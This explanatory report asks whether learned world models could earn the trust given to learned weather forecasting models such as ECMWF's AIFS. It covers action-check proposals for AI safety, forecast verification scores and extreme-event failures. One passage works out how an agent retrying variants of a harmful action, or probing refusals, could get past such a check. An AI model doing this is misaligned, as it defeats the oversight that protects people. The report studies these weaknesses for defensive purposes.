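# Whether learned world models of open environments could earn the trust given to learned weather models

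## What is being compared, and what does trust mean here?

A learned weather model is a neural network trained on past states of the atmosphere to predict the next state, with no equations of motion built in. Older forecasting systems, which are still in use, solve such equations numerically on a grid of points. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run a learned model operationally alongside its physics-based system since February 2025. ECMWF (2026) announced the second version of the learned model on 12 May 2026, together with an upgrade of the physics-based system.

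Some AI safety researchers want a similar model to predict the effects of an AI system's actions, so that a person or a program could stop harmful actions before they take effect. A network that was given no laws of motion can forecast the global atmosphere well enough for public use, which suggests that another network might be able to forecast the effects of a software update or an online payment. Meteorologists and safety researchers rarely refer to each other's work, so much of the comparison between their models is an inference from research that neither group did for this purpose.

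### From one state of the atmosphere to the next

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS*, introduced ECMWF's model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe version 1.1.0, which ECMWF released in August 2025 to correct a rainfall problem in the first operational version. The model represents the atmosphere as a long list of numbers: temperature, humidity, wind and a few other quantities at 13 pressure levels and at the surface, for points about a quarter of a degree apart. The network takes two such lists, one for six hours ago and one for now, and returns the list for six hours ahead:

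*x*(t + 6h) = *f*( *x*(t − 6h), *x*(t) )

To forecast further ahead, the program feeds its output back in as input. It uses the present state and the six-hour prediction to predict the state at hour 12, and so on. A ten-day forecast takes forty steps and about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

Training has two phases. In the first, the network learns to predict a single six-hour step using data from 1979 to 2022 in ERA5, ECMWF's main reanalysis, a complete record of past weather made by fitting a physics-based model to historical observations. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the recorded state. Small errors can grow when predictions are fed back in as inputs, so in the second phase the network trains on chains of its own predictions, which lengthen from one step to twelve (72 hours). This phase uses ECMWF's operational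 estimates of the atmosphere from 2016 to 2022. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) adds that recent years are preferable because they match the current climate better and the observations behind them are denser.

Learned weather models still depend on physics, even though they contain no equations of motion. A physics-based model helped produce the training record and helps produce the starting state for each live forecast. Moldovan and colleagues also added some physical limits to AIFS by hand. An earlier version sometimes predicted negative rainfall, or more rain from convection than rain in total, and the update has final layers that make both impossible. It still does not enforce conservation of mass or energy.

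A single run gives only one possible outcome, so in July 2025 ECMWF put into operation a separate version that produces an ensemble, a set of 51 forecasts from the same start that together show how uncertain the outcome is (ECMWF, 2025). If five of them predict a gale at a port, a first estimate of the chance of a gale there is about 10%.

### Adding an action

A world model predicts how an environment will change if someone or something takes a given action. That is a narrower use of the term than is common. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), find no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Their own account starts from a loop between an agent and its surroundings. The surroundings are in some state *s*, which the agent sees only in part; the agent takes an action *a*; and a new state follows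 with probability

*P*( *s*(t+1) | *s*(t), *a*(t) )

On this account a useful model has to capture what changes under intervention, which is more than knowing which observations tend to occur together.

The world model equation adds an action, *a*, to the weather equation. AIFS has no input for an action, and forecasters never need it to predict what would happen if somebody intervened in the atmosphere. A world model does have to predict the effects of actions, so its quality depends on action coverage, the extent to which its training data contain the actions that people will later ask about. An action unlike any in the data is out-of-distribution, and good average performance is weak evidence that the model will predict its effects correctly.

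An action check uses a world model to decide, before an AI's action takes effect, whether to allow it. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up space on a server, and the agent proposes to delete a folder of logs that nobody has opened for eleven months. A fixed permission rule can check the command and whether the folder is on a protected list. An action check would try to predict the deletion's consequences. There may be none, or it may be that an auditor's program reads those logs every January and the company has a legal duty to keep them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model makes it possible to verify relations between an AI's inputs and the eventual outcomes, rather than only relations between its inputs and its outputs.

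The auditor in this example is nowhere on the server. This kind of setting is an open environment, meaning that nobody can list all of its relevant variables, actors and rules beforehand. The web, a city and an economy are all open environments.

A check can err by blocking a harmless deletion or by allowing a harmful one. Recall, the share of harmful actions that the check flags, measures how well it avoids the second error. A check that blocks everything has perfect recall but is useless, so recall means little without the false alarm rate.

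### Two safety proposals that need a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification, written in the terms of that model, defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof that others can audit, that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For the server, the model might describe files, programs and their schedules, and the specification might require that no scheduled program loses a file it reads. The verifier would have to show that this stays true after the deletion in every course of events that the model allows. Under the definition, the world model should also cover all future effects relevant to the specification, if feasible by over-approximation,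 which means allowing for every outcome that could really happen, even if that also lets in some that could not.

The same paper ranks ways of building world models from level 0 (no model at all) to level 5 (a specification that holds in all possible worlds, so no model is needed). Level 1 is "a trained black-box world simulator". Level 3 requires models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. A learned weather model would presumably sit at level 1, near the bottom for safety, even though such models have done so well in meteorology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that hand-built models may not be accurate enough for an AI that deals with human users or the world economy, and that in those settings the model will have to come from machine learning or some other automatic method.

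The other proposal, Scientist AI, comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he co-leads. Bengio also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. One intended use is as a guardrail on other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes various harms, and the action would go ahead only if that risk were tolerable. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give sample questions, such as whether running a piece of source code will pose a security risk.

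Such a system returns the probability that a sentence is true, given a context, and unlike AIFS it doesn't have to return a whole future state. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule that compares the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds of harm if it abstains, and withholds the action when the difference exceeds a threshold set by people. (The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*).) If deleting the logs carries a 1% chance of serious loss and leaving them alone carries a 0.1% chance, acting multiplies the odds by about ten, and the difference in natural log-odds is 2.3.

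Their safety argument addresses only the danger that the predictor itself acquires hidden goals. It excludes mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. It measures harm against the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the available data, and leaves open whether those data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards. A predictor without hidden goals would still approve the deletion if it had never encountered audit rules. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

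### Trust for a particular job

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker has argued against trying to decide whether a model is trustworthy in general. In *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), she held that when a climate model's output fits the observations, the fit may confirm a hypothesis about the model's adequacy for a particular purpose, but not the model itself. On this adequacy-for-purpose view, one judges a model by whether it serves a particular use, and its overall resemblance to reality matters only as far as that use requires.

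Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, made the idea more exact. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieved the purpose. Adequacy for a type of use is more demanding, because uses of that type must be very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a model used to predict whether storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane, will exceed hazardous levels at certain places on the US coast within 48 hours. The type of use includes the forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, their method, and background circumstances such as working computers and a climate like today's. A change in any of these can make the model inadequate. By the same reasoning, a world model could be adequate for flagging risky deletions to an administrator but inadequate for approving them overnight with nobody watching.

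One direct test of a model's adequacy is to look at a sample of its real uses. Parker points out that this is sometimes undesirable, since nobody wants to wait for a reactor breach to learn whether a fallout model works. It is impossible when the model describes situations that never occur. Action checks run into both problems. When a check blocks an action, no one finds out whether the action would have done harm.

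ECMWF's *Adoption of Ethical Principles for Machine Learning in the Meteorological Domain* notes that the usefulness of forecasts depends strongly on decision makers' trust, which is not only a matter of forecast quality. A workable definition is that people trust a model when they rely on it for specific decisions because of its known record, and have alternatives available. The focus on specific decisions comes from Parker. This report adds the record and the alternatives, based on the practice of forecasting centres, where a learned model runs next to a physics-based one and anybody can compare the two.

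### A record and a proof

The word "verification" has two unrelated meanings in these fields. Forecast verification compares past forecasts with later observations. For probability forecasts, it checks calibration, which is whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and uses proper scores, which are best on average when forecasters state the probabilities they actually believe. When more than 200 experts met in October 2025 to discuss how to evaluate AI forecasts before operational use, the World Meteorological Organization's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) presented forecast verification as a large part of deciding whether AI weather models deserve trust.

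Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, as described by a model, meets a stated requirement. The proof applies to the real system only if the model is accurate in the respects the proof relies on. For example, a proof might show that the server agent never deletes a file before the nightly backup has copied it, in a model where the backup runs at midnight. If an administrator has since moved the backup to two in the morning, the proof is still valid for the model, but the real agent can delete files before they are copied.

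Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and give a simple way to adjust for it. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that provably meets its specification over *n* steps in the model should then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for a hundred steps and 37% for a thousand. The proof does not establish the size of ε, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. The obvious source is a record of the model's predictions compared with what happened, which is a form of forecast verification.

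Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be right, but it shows only that an accurate model could exist, and people relying on an action check need reasons to think their own model is accurate. The paper's practical suggestions seem more useful for this. They want a world model to represent the limits of its own applicability, which amounts to a declared operating range, the conditions within which its makers claim that its predictions hold. They also want monitors that check for signs of model error while the AI runs, with a backup system to take over.

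### What the weather made easy

Weather forecasters seem to have gathered their evidence under unusually favorable conditions. One is that they can frequently check their predictions against observations. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026), the current ensemble runs four times a day and forecasts 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. That makes 240 dated global predictions a day, counting the ensemble at each step as one prediction, and all of them can be checked within about two weeks.

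Another is decades of data that stay valid. The atmosphere is close to stationary, meaning that the relationships governing it change little over time, so data from a storm in 1979 are still useful for learning about storms now. It is not perfectly stationary, as the retraining on recent years shows. Streets can change faster. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without intervention, a record that might stop being a guide if human drivers got used to such cars and began to drive more aggressively around them.

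The atmosphere is also, in a loose sense, a closed physical system. Sunlight and the sea affect it, but a fixed list of physical quantities under fixed laws accounts for most of what it does next. The variables that AIFS uses fit in one table, and no one could make a comparable table for the web.

A fourth condition, which meteorologists have had little reason to state, is that the system being predicted does not control which predictions people rely on. Weather meets this condition, but an AI agent does not, because the actions it proposes determine which predictions its action check has to make. Fornasiere and colleagues discuss a related problem, that a forecast can change what it forecasts once people act on it. Selection by the agent would remain a problem even if predictions never had this effect. Suppose a check has 99.9% recall and an agent tries up to a thousand variants of a harmful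 action, stopping if one gets through. If the check's errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 63%. Errors on near-identical variants are probably correlated, which would lower the figure for blind retries, but an agent that used refusals to find the check's weaknesses could raise it.

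## How did learned weather models earn trust?

Learned weather models went from research projects to public forecasting in about three years. An agreed test came first, in 2020, when a public benchmark called WeatherBench set out a common dataset, a split between training and test years, and standard scores. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) gives a timeline of the models that followed. In February 2022 Ryan Keisler's neural network, with grid points one degree apart, was competitive with the US weather service's global model. In November 2022 Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones more accurately than the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), ECMWF's physics-based model. A month later, Google DeepMind's GraphCast had skill comparable to the IFS on many variables.

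These tests used past weather, and the learned models typically started from ERA5, which is not ready in time for a live forecast. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study that came closer to live forecasting conditions by starting Pangu-Weather and the IFS from the same state.

ECMWF began running its own model, AIFS, four times a day in October 2023 and made the forecasts public (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS Single 1.1.0*). The model had been producing live forecasts for sixteen months when it became operational on 25 February 2025. That version, AIFS Single, gives one forecast per run. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July 2025, and ECMWF upgraded both to version 2 on 12 May 2026. The additions include ocean waves, snow cover and a new level high in the stratosphere (Clare,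 Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*).

ECMWF has since started several experimental systems. In October 2026 it introduced ten-day forecasts of aerosols and reactive gases (ECMWF, 2026). On 4 December it announced a model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead (ECMWF, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

### From a forecast to a scorecard

Suppose AIFS and the IFS each produce a forecast starting at midnight UTC on 1 January. Both start from ECMWF's analysis, its best estimate of the current atmosphere, which combines recent observations with a short physics-based forecast. At midnight on 4 January, weather stations around the world report the temperature two metres above the ground, and balloons send back temperature, humidity and wind from higher up. A program takes each model's three-day forecast for each station's location and subtracts the measured value. It repeats this for other lead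 times and start dates, and averages the errors by region.

A single day's result depends heavily on luck, so the comparison has to run for months. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for version 2 of AIFS Single covers forecasts started at midnight and noon every day from January to March 2026, at ten lead times. That makes 180 forecasts and 1,800 comparisons per variable, with separate results for eleven regions. A scorecard shows the averages as a grid of coloured boxes. Blue means the new model did better than the baseline, red means it did worse, and a frame marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 95% level. The baseline here is the previous version of AIFS. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson use a similar scorecard to compare the learned ensemble with the physics-based one.

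ECMWF uses both station and balloon reports and the analysis as references. The reports are direct measurements, but they are sparse over the oceans, and each describes a single point, whereas AIFS works with points about 30 km apart. The analysis covers the whole globe, but a physics-based model helps produce it, so that model's errors can end up in the reference.

### Three scores

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a miss:

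RMSE = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)² ]

Here *f*ᵢ is the forecast for place *i*, *o*ᵢ is the observed value and *N* is the number of places. Because the errors are squared, one large error raises the RMSE more than several small ones, which can favour vague forecasts. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls on one town and none on its neighbour. A forecast that predicts the right amount of rain but puts it over the wrong town has an RMSE of 10 mm, while a forecast of 5 mm for both towns has an RMSE of 5 mm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the misplaced shower counts as an error in both towns.

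AIFS Single learns by minimising squared error, and its maps are smoother than real weather. In *Webinar 2*, a briefing for working forecasters, Plumridge and Haiden (2025) showed that its winds start to lose energy, and so detail, at scales below around 1,000 km on day one and 2,000 km on day ten, compared with about 100 km for the IFS.

The anomaly correlation (ACC) measures whether the forecast has the right pattern of departures from normal:

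ACC = Σ (*f*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)(*o*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) / √[ Σ (*f*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)² × Σ (*o*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)² ]

The new term, *c*ᵢ, is the normal value for that place and time of year. A perfect forecast has an ACC of 1, and one unrelated to the actual pattern has an ACC of about 0. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) measure progress in days by tracking the lead time at which the ACC drops below 80%.

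Halving every predicted departure from normal leaves the ACC unchanged, so a model that makes every storm too weak can still score well. Scorecards therefore also include forecast activity, which is the standard deviation of the predicted departures and would fall by half in this case.

For ensembles ECMWF uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). With *M* forecasts *x*₁ to *x*_M and an observed value *y*, it is

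CRPS = (1/*M*) Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *y*| − (1/2*M*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|

The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the observation. The second is half the average distance between the forecasts themselves. Lower scores are better.

Suppose four forecasts for a station are 1, 2, 3 and 6 °C, and the thermometer shows 4 °C. The forecasts miss by 3, 2, 1 and 2 degrees, an average of 2. The six pairs of forecasts differ by 1, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3 degrees, a total of 16. The double sum includes each pair twice, so it is 32, and dividing it by 2 × 4² gives 1. The CRPS is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 °C.

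An overconfident ensemble of 1, 1, 2 and 2 °C would have scored 2.25 °C. A very wide one of −6, 0, 8 and 14 °C would have scored 2.75 °C, although its average is exactly right. The CRPS is a proper score, so in the long run overconfident or overly vague forecasts score worse than forecasts that give the true probabilities. ECMWF trained the first AIFS ENS on a version of the CRPS, and Plumridge and Haiden report that the ensemble's forecasts do not lose activity as the lead time grows.

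### Where AIFS leads and where it trails

*Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that across 2025 the errors in AIFS's medium-range forecasts, roughly three to fifteen days ahead, were typically 5–15% lower than those of the physics-based forecasts. AIFS was much better at predicting where tropical cyclones would go, but it tended to underestimate their strength. The table gives more specific results, all relative to the physics-based system.

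| Quantity and model version | Reference | Result for the learned model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale pattern, Northern Hemisphere, 2023 (Single 1.1) | Analysis | 12–24 hours ahead in skill, days 3–10 | Moldovan and colleagues |
| Daily rainfall, 2023 (Single 1.1) | Stations | About one day ahead in skill | Moldovan and colleagues |
| Daily rainfall above 10 mm, 2023 (Single 1.1) | Stations | Worse | Moldovan and colleagues |
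| Upper-air variables (ENS 1) | Analysis and balloons | Up to 25% better | Lang and Magnusson |
| Temperature at 100 hPa, about 16 km up (ENS 1) | Analysis and balloons | Worse, less so against balloons | Lang and Magnusson |
| Wind 10 m above ground (ENS 1) | Stations | Worse | Lang and Magnusson |
| Wave height (Single 2) | Satellites | Errors about 10% lower | Clare and colleagues |

A lead of 12 to 24 hours means, for example, that a six-day AIFS forecast is about as good as a five-day or five-and-a-half-day IFS forecast. Percentages are harder to interpret. Plumridge and Haiden converted the CRPS to a scale on which 0 is no better than quoting the usual climate and 1 is perfect. On that scale, the learned ensemble's skill for temperature between July and October 2025 was about 15% higher than the physics-based ensemble's, but the difference was only 0.05, which implies a rise from roughly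 0.33 to 0.38. For rainfall, a similar 15% increase was a difference of 0.03. These gains are real, but the public might not notice them from one week to the next.

The result for heavy rain depends partly on the choice of score. Moldovan and colleagues used the Peirce skill score, which is the share of heavy-rain events that the model predicted minus the share of other cases in which it raised a false alarm. AIFS predicts heavy rain too rarely, so it misses events and scores below the IFS. Plumridge and Haiden used the equitable threat score for totals above 30 mm and found AIFS ahead, especially outside winter. When events are rare, false alarms lower this score more than they lower the Peirce score, which may explain some of the disagreement. A model that seldom predicts heavy rain but is usually right when it does can score below another model on the Peirce measure and above it on the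 equitable threat score. People choosing an action check would face a similar choice, and they should give most weight to recall if a missed harm could be disastrous.

A forecast's score also depends on the reference used to check it. Lang and Magnusson found that AIFS ENS appeared worse than the physics-based ensemble in the first days of a forecast when they compared both with the analysis, but not when they compared both with station and balloon observations. This is probably because the physics-based model, the IFS, helped to make the analysis, so its short forecasts share some of the analysis's errors.

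Something similar may have happened in the Arctic with version 2. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that near-surface temperature errors there were up to 30% larger than before when each version was compared with the analysis it started from. The analysis had also changed, because the upgraded IFS represents snow on sea ice differently. The increase in error was less evident when the forecasts were compared with observations, and AIFS ENS still generally predicted Arctic temperature better than the new IFS.

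ECMWF has repaired some weaknesses by changing the training. AIFS Single's training originally gave little weight to errors high in the atmosphere, and its stratospheric forecasts suffered. Moldovan and colleagues set a minimum weight for the upper levels, after which the model overtook the IFS on temperature at 100 hPa. Clare and colleagues then added variables at 10 hPa and made other small changes, and report a further gain of three days in skill at 50 and 100 hPa. Regular scores for each level revealed both the weakness and the improvement.

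### Open forecasts, rivals and a list of faults

Scores were only part of what persuaded forecasters. Moldovan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that forecasters also want physically plausible output and weather patterns they recognise. In *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate* (2024), McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom also list experience with a model over time, documented performance across extreme events, and developers who work with users.

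A much older example than AIFS is a small neural network that has predicted since the late 2000s when the shallow waters off Texas will become cold enough to stun sea turtles. Barge operators first acted on its forecast in January 2010, when they voluntarily stopped traffic with 48 hours' notice. Its forecasts now reach 120 hours ahead, and public agencies use them to agree with companies on the timing of each stoppage. Users know the model from using it repeatedly for one narrow purpose.

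Outsiders can try AIFS for themselves because ECMWF publishes its forecasts and the trained network, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. Comparing forecasts between centres was already routine. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) marks two decades of a shared archive that researchers use to compare ensembles from different countries. ECMWF also ran other developers' learned models every day, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and put charts of their performance beside those of AIFS. It stopped these runs when version 2 arrived, so this comparison is no longer available.

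Each year a committee of ECMWF's member states reviews the results. In its October 2025 assessment, which Haiden and Chevallier reproduce, the committee welcomed the information that ECMWF had provided to help users build trust. It also noted that learned forecasts are less "jumpy", meaning that successive forecasts for the same date change less. It judged ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, similar in performance to several others.

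The most instructive episode came after AIFS Single became operational, when its forecasts began to show blobs of rain in places with clear skies. ECMWF's public list, *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, mentions one spot in the Fens of eastern England and another in southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm.

Pinnington, who calls the fault "Rain Pox", explains that AIFS had learned a physically wrong relationship between soil moisture and rainfall. An upgrade of the IFS then changed the soil moisture in the starting states, which exposed the error. ECMWF (2025) disclosed a problem with soil moisture in the IFS forecasts, apparently the same one, and apologised for not telling users sooner about an emergency fix made on 14 May 2025. ECMWF also retrained AIFS so that soil moisture counted a hundred times less in training, and the false rain disappeared.

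According to the list, the retrained model had equivalent skill and bias, so average scores were almost the same with and without the fault and would have been a poor way to find it. Bröcker and colleagues write that skilled people usually discover such problems, for example rain over deserts, by looking at maps, and that their judgement is hard to turn into a metric. This matters for action checks because a world model could have excellent average scores and still approve one rare kind of harmful action every time. People can see false rain on a map, but there may be no comparable display of an action's predicted consequences.

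### What the scores leave untested

Bröcker and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a 2024 workshop of forecasters and statisticians, list several gaps. One is that tests of learned models have covered a few years at most, which is short for an atmosphere with slow variations and rare extremes. They acknowledge that this also limits tests of physics-based models. ECMWF kept the years 2007 to 2011 out of training when it developed its six-week model, because the events that matter most at that range happen only a few times a year.

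A more fundamental difference is that designers build many physical balances, such as the conservation of mass, into a physics-based model, whereas a learned model must acquire them from data and may fail to. If a physics-based model violates one of these balances, its design or code must contain a mistake. Testers can confirm that a learned model respects a balance in the cases they examine, but they have less reason to expect the same in the next case. World models that learn from data would have this weakness too.

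The paper also raises the question of whether it is circular to train a model on a score and then evaluate it on the same score. The smoothness of AIFS Single suggests that it is, since blurring lowers the squared error without making the maps more realistic. In version 2 of AIFS Single, Chantry and colleagues at ECMWF accepted slightly worse RMSE and ACC in exchange for less smoothing, because they considered the result a more useful forecast.

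Independence is also a concern, because most developers train and test on the same reanalysis, ERA5. A learned model can reproduce ERA5's errors and still score well. Testing against station data reduces this problem. Organisations that sell or publish forecasts also have an incentive to choose the variables, periods and measures that make their own model look good. Shared tests that developers cannot choose reduce that bias. Bröcker and colleagues want the research community to run more such tests, with human judgement as well as automatic scores.

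### What forecasters rely on AIFS for

AIFS now supplies routine global forecasts up to 15 days ahead, with round-the-clock support, and they arrive earlier than those from the physics-based IFS. Since May 2026 its ensemble has also forecast waves and tropical cyclone tracks. The IFS still runs alongside AIFS and has grid points about 9 km apart, compared with 31 km for AIFS. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the IFS as "indispensable" for fine detail and for interactions between the atmosphere and other parts of the Earth system.

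AIFS takes its starting state from the IFS, so changes to the IFS can make AIFS forecasts worse. When Clare and colleagues started the first version of AIFS from the analysis of the upgraded IFS, errors in near-surface temperature grew by up to 20%. ECMWF therefore had to replace both systems on the same day, after fine-tuning the new AIFS with only about five months of data from the upgraded IFS. Forecasting directly from observations would remove this dependence. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) reports that a prototype that does this now runs every day, though only as an experiment and with a limited subset of the available observations.

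Forecasters at the national weather services still decide what to do with the output. They weigh ECMWF's forecasts against those of other models and issue the warnings. They can use ECMWF's lists of known faults to judge when to be sceptical. *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*, for instance, lists unphysical pressure and temperature values over high ground beyond day ten, and an ensemble that is too spread out on average.

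Storm Hans, which struck the southern Alps in April 2025, shows how forecasters can use the models together. Up to 446 mm of rain fell in 24 hours. Lang and Magnusson found that both ensembles indicated early that an extreme event was possible, but both predicted too little rain, AIFS ENS more so. A forecaster in northern Italy could reasonably have used AIFS as one of the early signals and the finer physics-based model to estimate the amounts, while still expecting more rain than either predicted.

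## Where does trust in learned weather models run out?

ECMWF's scorecards average thousands of forecasts, nearly all for weather that resembles something in the training data. They therefore provide little evidence about unfamiliar weather, such as "gray swans", the researchers' term for extreme events that are physically possible but so rare that the historical record has no example of them. The equations in a physics-based model apply at 45 °C just as they do at 35 °C, but a learned model relies only on its training examples, so it might fail on the days when people most need a warning.

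### Taking the strongest storms out of the training data

One way to find out is to remove a kind of event from the training data and test whether the model can still predict it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and others did this with tropical cyclones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, reports that a version of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, could not forecast category 5 storms when it was trained without cyclones of category 3, 4 or 5, the strongest categories. Another version, trained with those cyclones removed from only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, had skill on category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because it had learned about very strong cyclones from the other one.

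The researchers call this translocation, meaning that the model applies what it learned from equally strong or stronger events in other places. Extrapolation would mean predicting an unprecedented event after learning only from weaker ones, and the first version of FourCastNet showed no sign of it.

The later paper looks for the same difference in a real disaster. On 16 April 2024, a 100 by 100 km square around Dubai received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The highest such average for that area in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast and AIFS predicted a peak above 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, another learned model, predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead.

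The training data included storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more, so GraphCast did not have to extrapolate from Dubai's own weaker storms. To test whether it had, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on altered data in which no such storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai itself unchanged. The predicted peak fell to just over 30 mm, whereas it should have stayed about the same if GraphCast had been extrapolating from Dubai's storms. GraphCast still predicted the winds and pressure correctly, and its average accuracy over 72 test forecasts from 2024 barely changed, so ordinary scores would not have revealed that its forecast of the extreme rain had failed.

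The experiment capped the rain instead of removing the storms, so the altered data falsely taught GraphCast that storms like this stop at 30 mm. It still shows that examples from elsewhere strongly affect GraphCast's forecasts for Dubai. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, notes more generally that a record at one location may have precedents elsewhere in a global training sample.

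GraphCast also predicted too little rain for events near the upper end of its training data. Sun and colleagues examined the five heaviest rainfalls of this type between 2020 and 2023, each at least 90 mm in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted maxima of only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a case of 126 mm. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to smoothing, which weakens small, intense features even when the training data includes similar ones.

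Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) report a partial exception in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. They trained a model, StormGen, on rainfall over southeast Texas, leaving out the 96 most extreme storm sequences, including Hurricane Harvey. They gave it the first hours of each omitted storm and had it generate 32 continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of these came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity. However, they had set StormGen to produce extreme storms, and it generates scenarios for testing flood defences, whereas a forecaster also needs to know how likely each scenario is.

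If the difficulty is a lack of examples, more examples should help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a worldwide database of past cyclones as well as ordinary global analyses. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size had an average advantage of a day or more over leading operational models. This remedy depends on having records of enough strong cyclones.

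### Record heat, cold and wind

A model's performance on one storm may not hold for others. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts more systematically in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Each case is one place at one time, so a single heatwave can account for thousands of cases.

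Over the whole year, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based IFS. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too mild for the records that occurred. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each model's forecasts were loosely capped near the local maximum in its training data.

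Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation, and thought learned ensembles would probably share it. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) derived a bound under which all data-driven models underestimate record extremes, with a bias that grows linearly.

### Why a perfect forecast can look too cautious

The three learned models in this test each give one forecast, and training on squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. An average forecast looks bad when judged only on days with extreme outcomes.

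Suppose the temperature, measured as a departure from normal in convenient units, is the forecast plus an error:

*y* = *m* + *e*

Let *m* and *e* be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). No average forecast could be better: whenever *m* is 2, the outcome averages 2. Now consider only the occasions when the outcome is 3. Sometimes the forecast was 3 and the error 0, and sometimes the forecast was 1 and the error 2. Because *m* and *e* vary equally, each contributes half of the outcome on average:

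average of *m* when *y* is 3 = 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5

The perfect forecast is therefore 1.5 too low on these occasions. It is 2 too low when the outcome is 4 and 3 too low when the outcome is 6. The shortfall grows linearly with the outcome, even though the forecast has no upper limit.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average outcome will on average underpredict outcomes selected for being high. For a given forecast situation, raising the selection threshold makes the underprediction worse or leaves it unchanged. A bias that grows with the size of the record is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot extrapolate.

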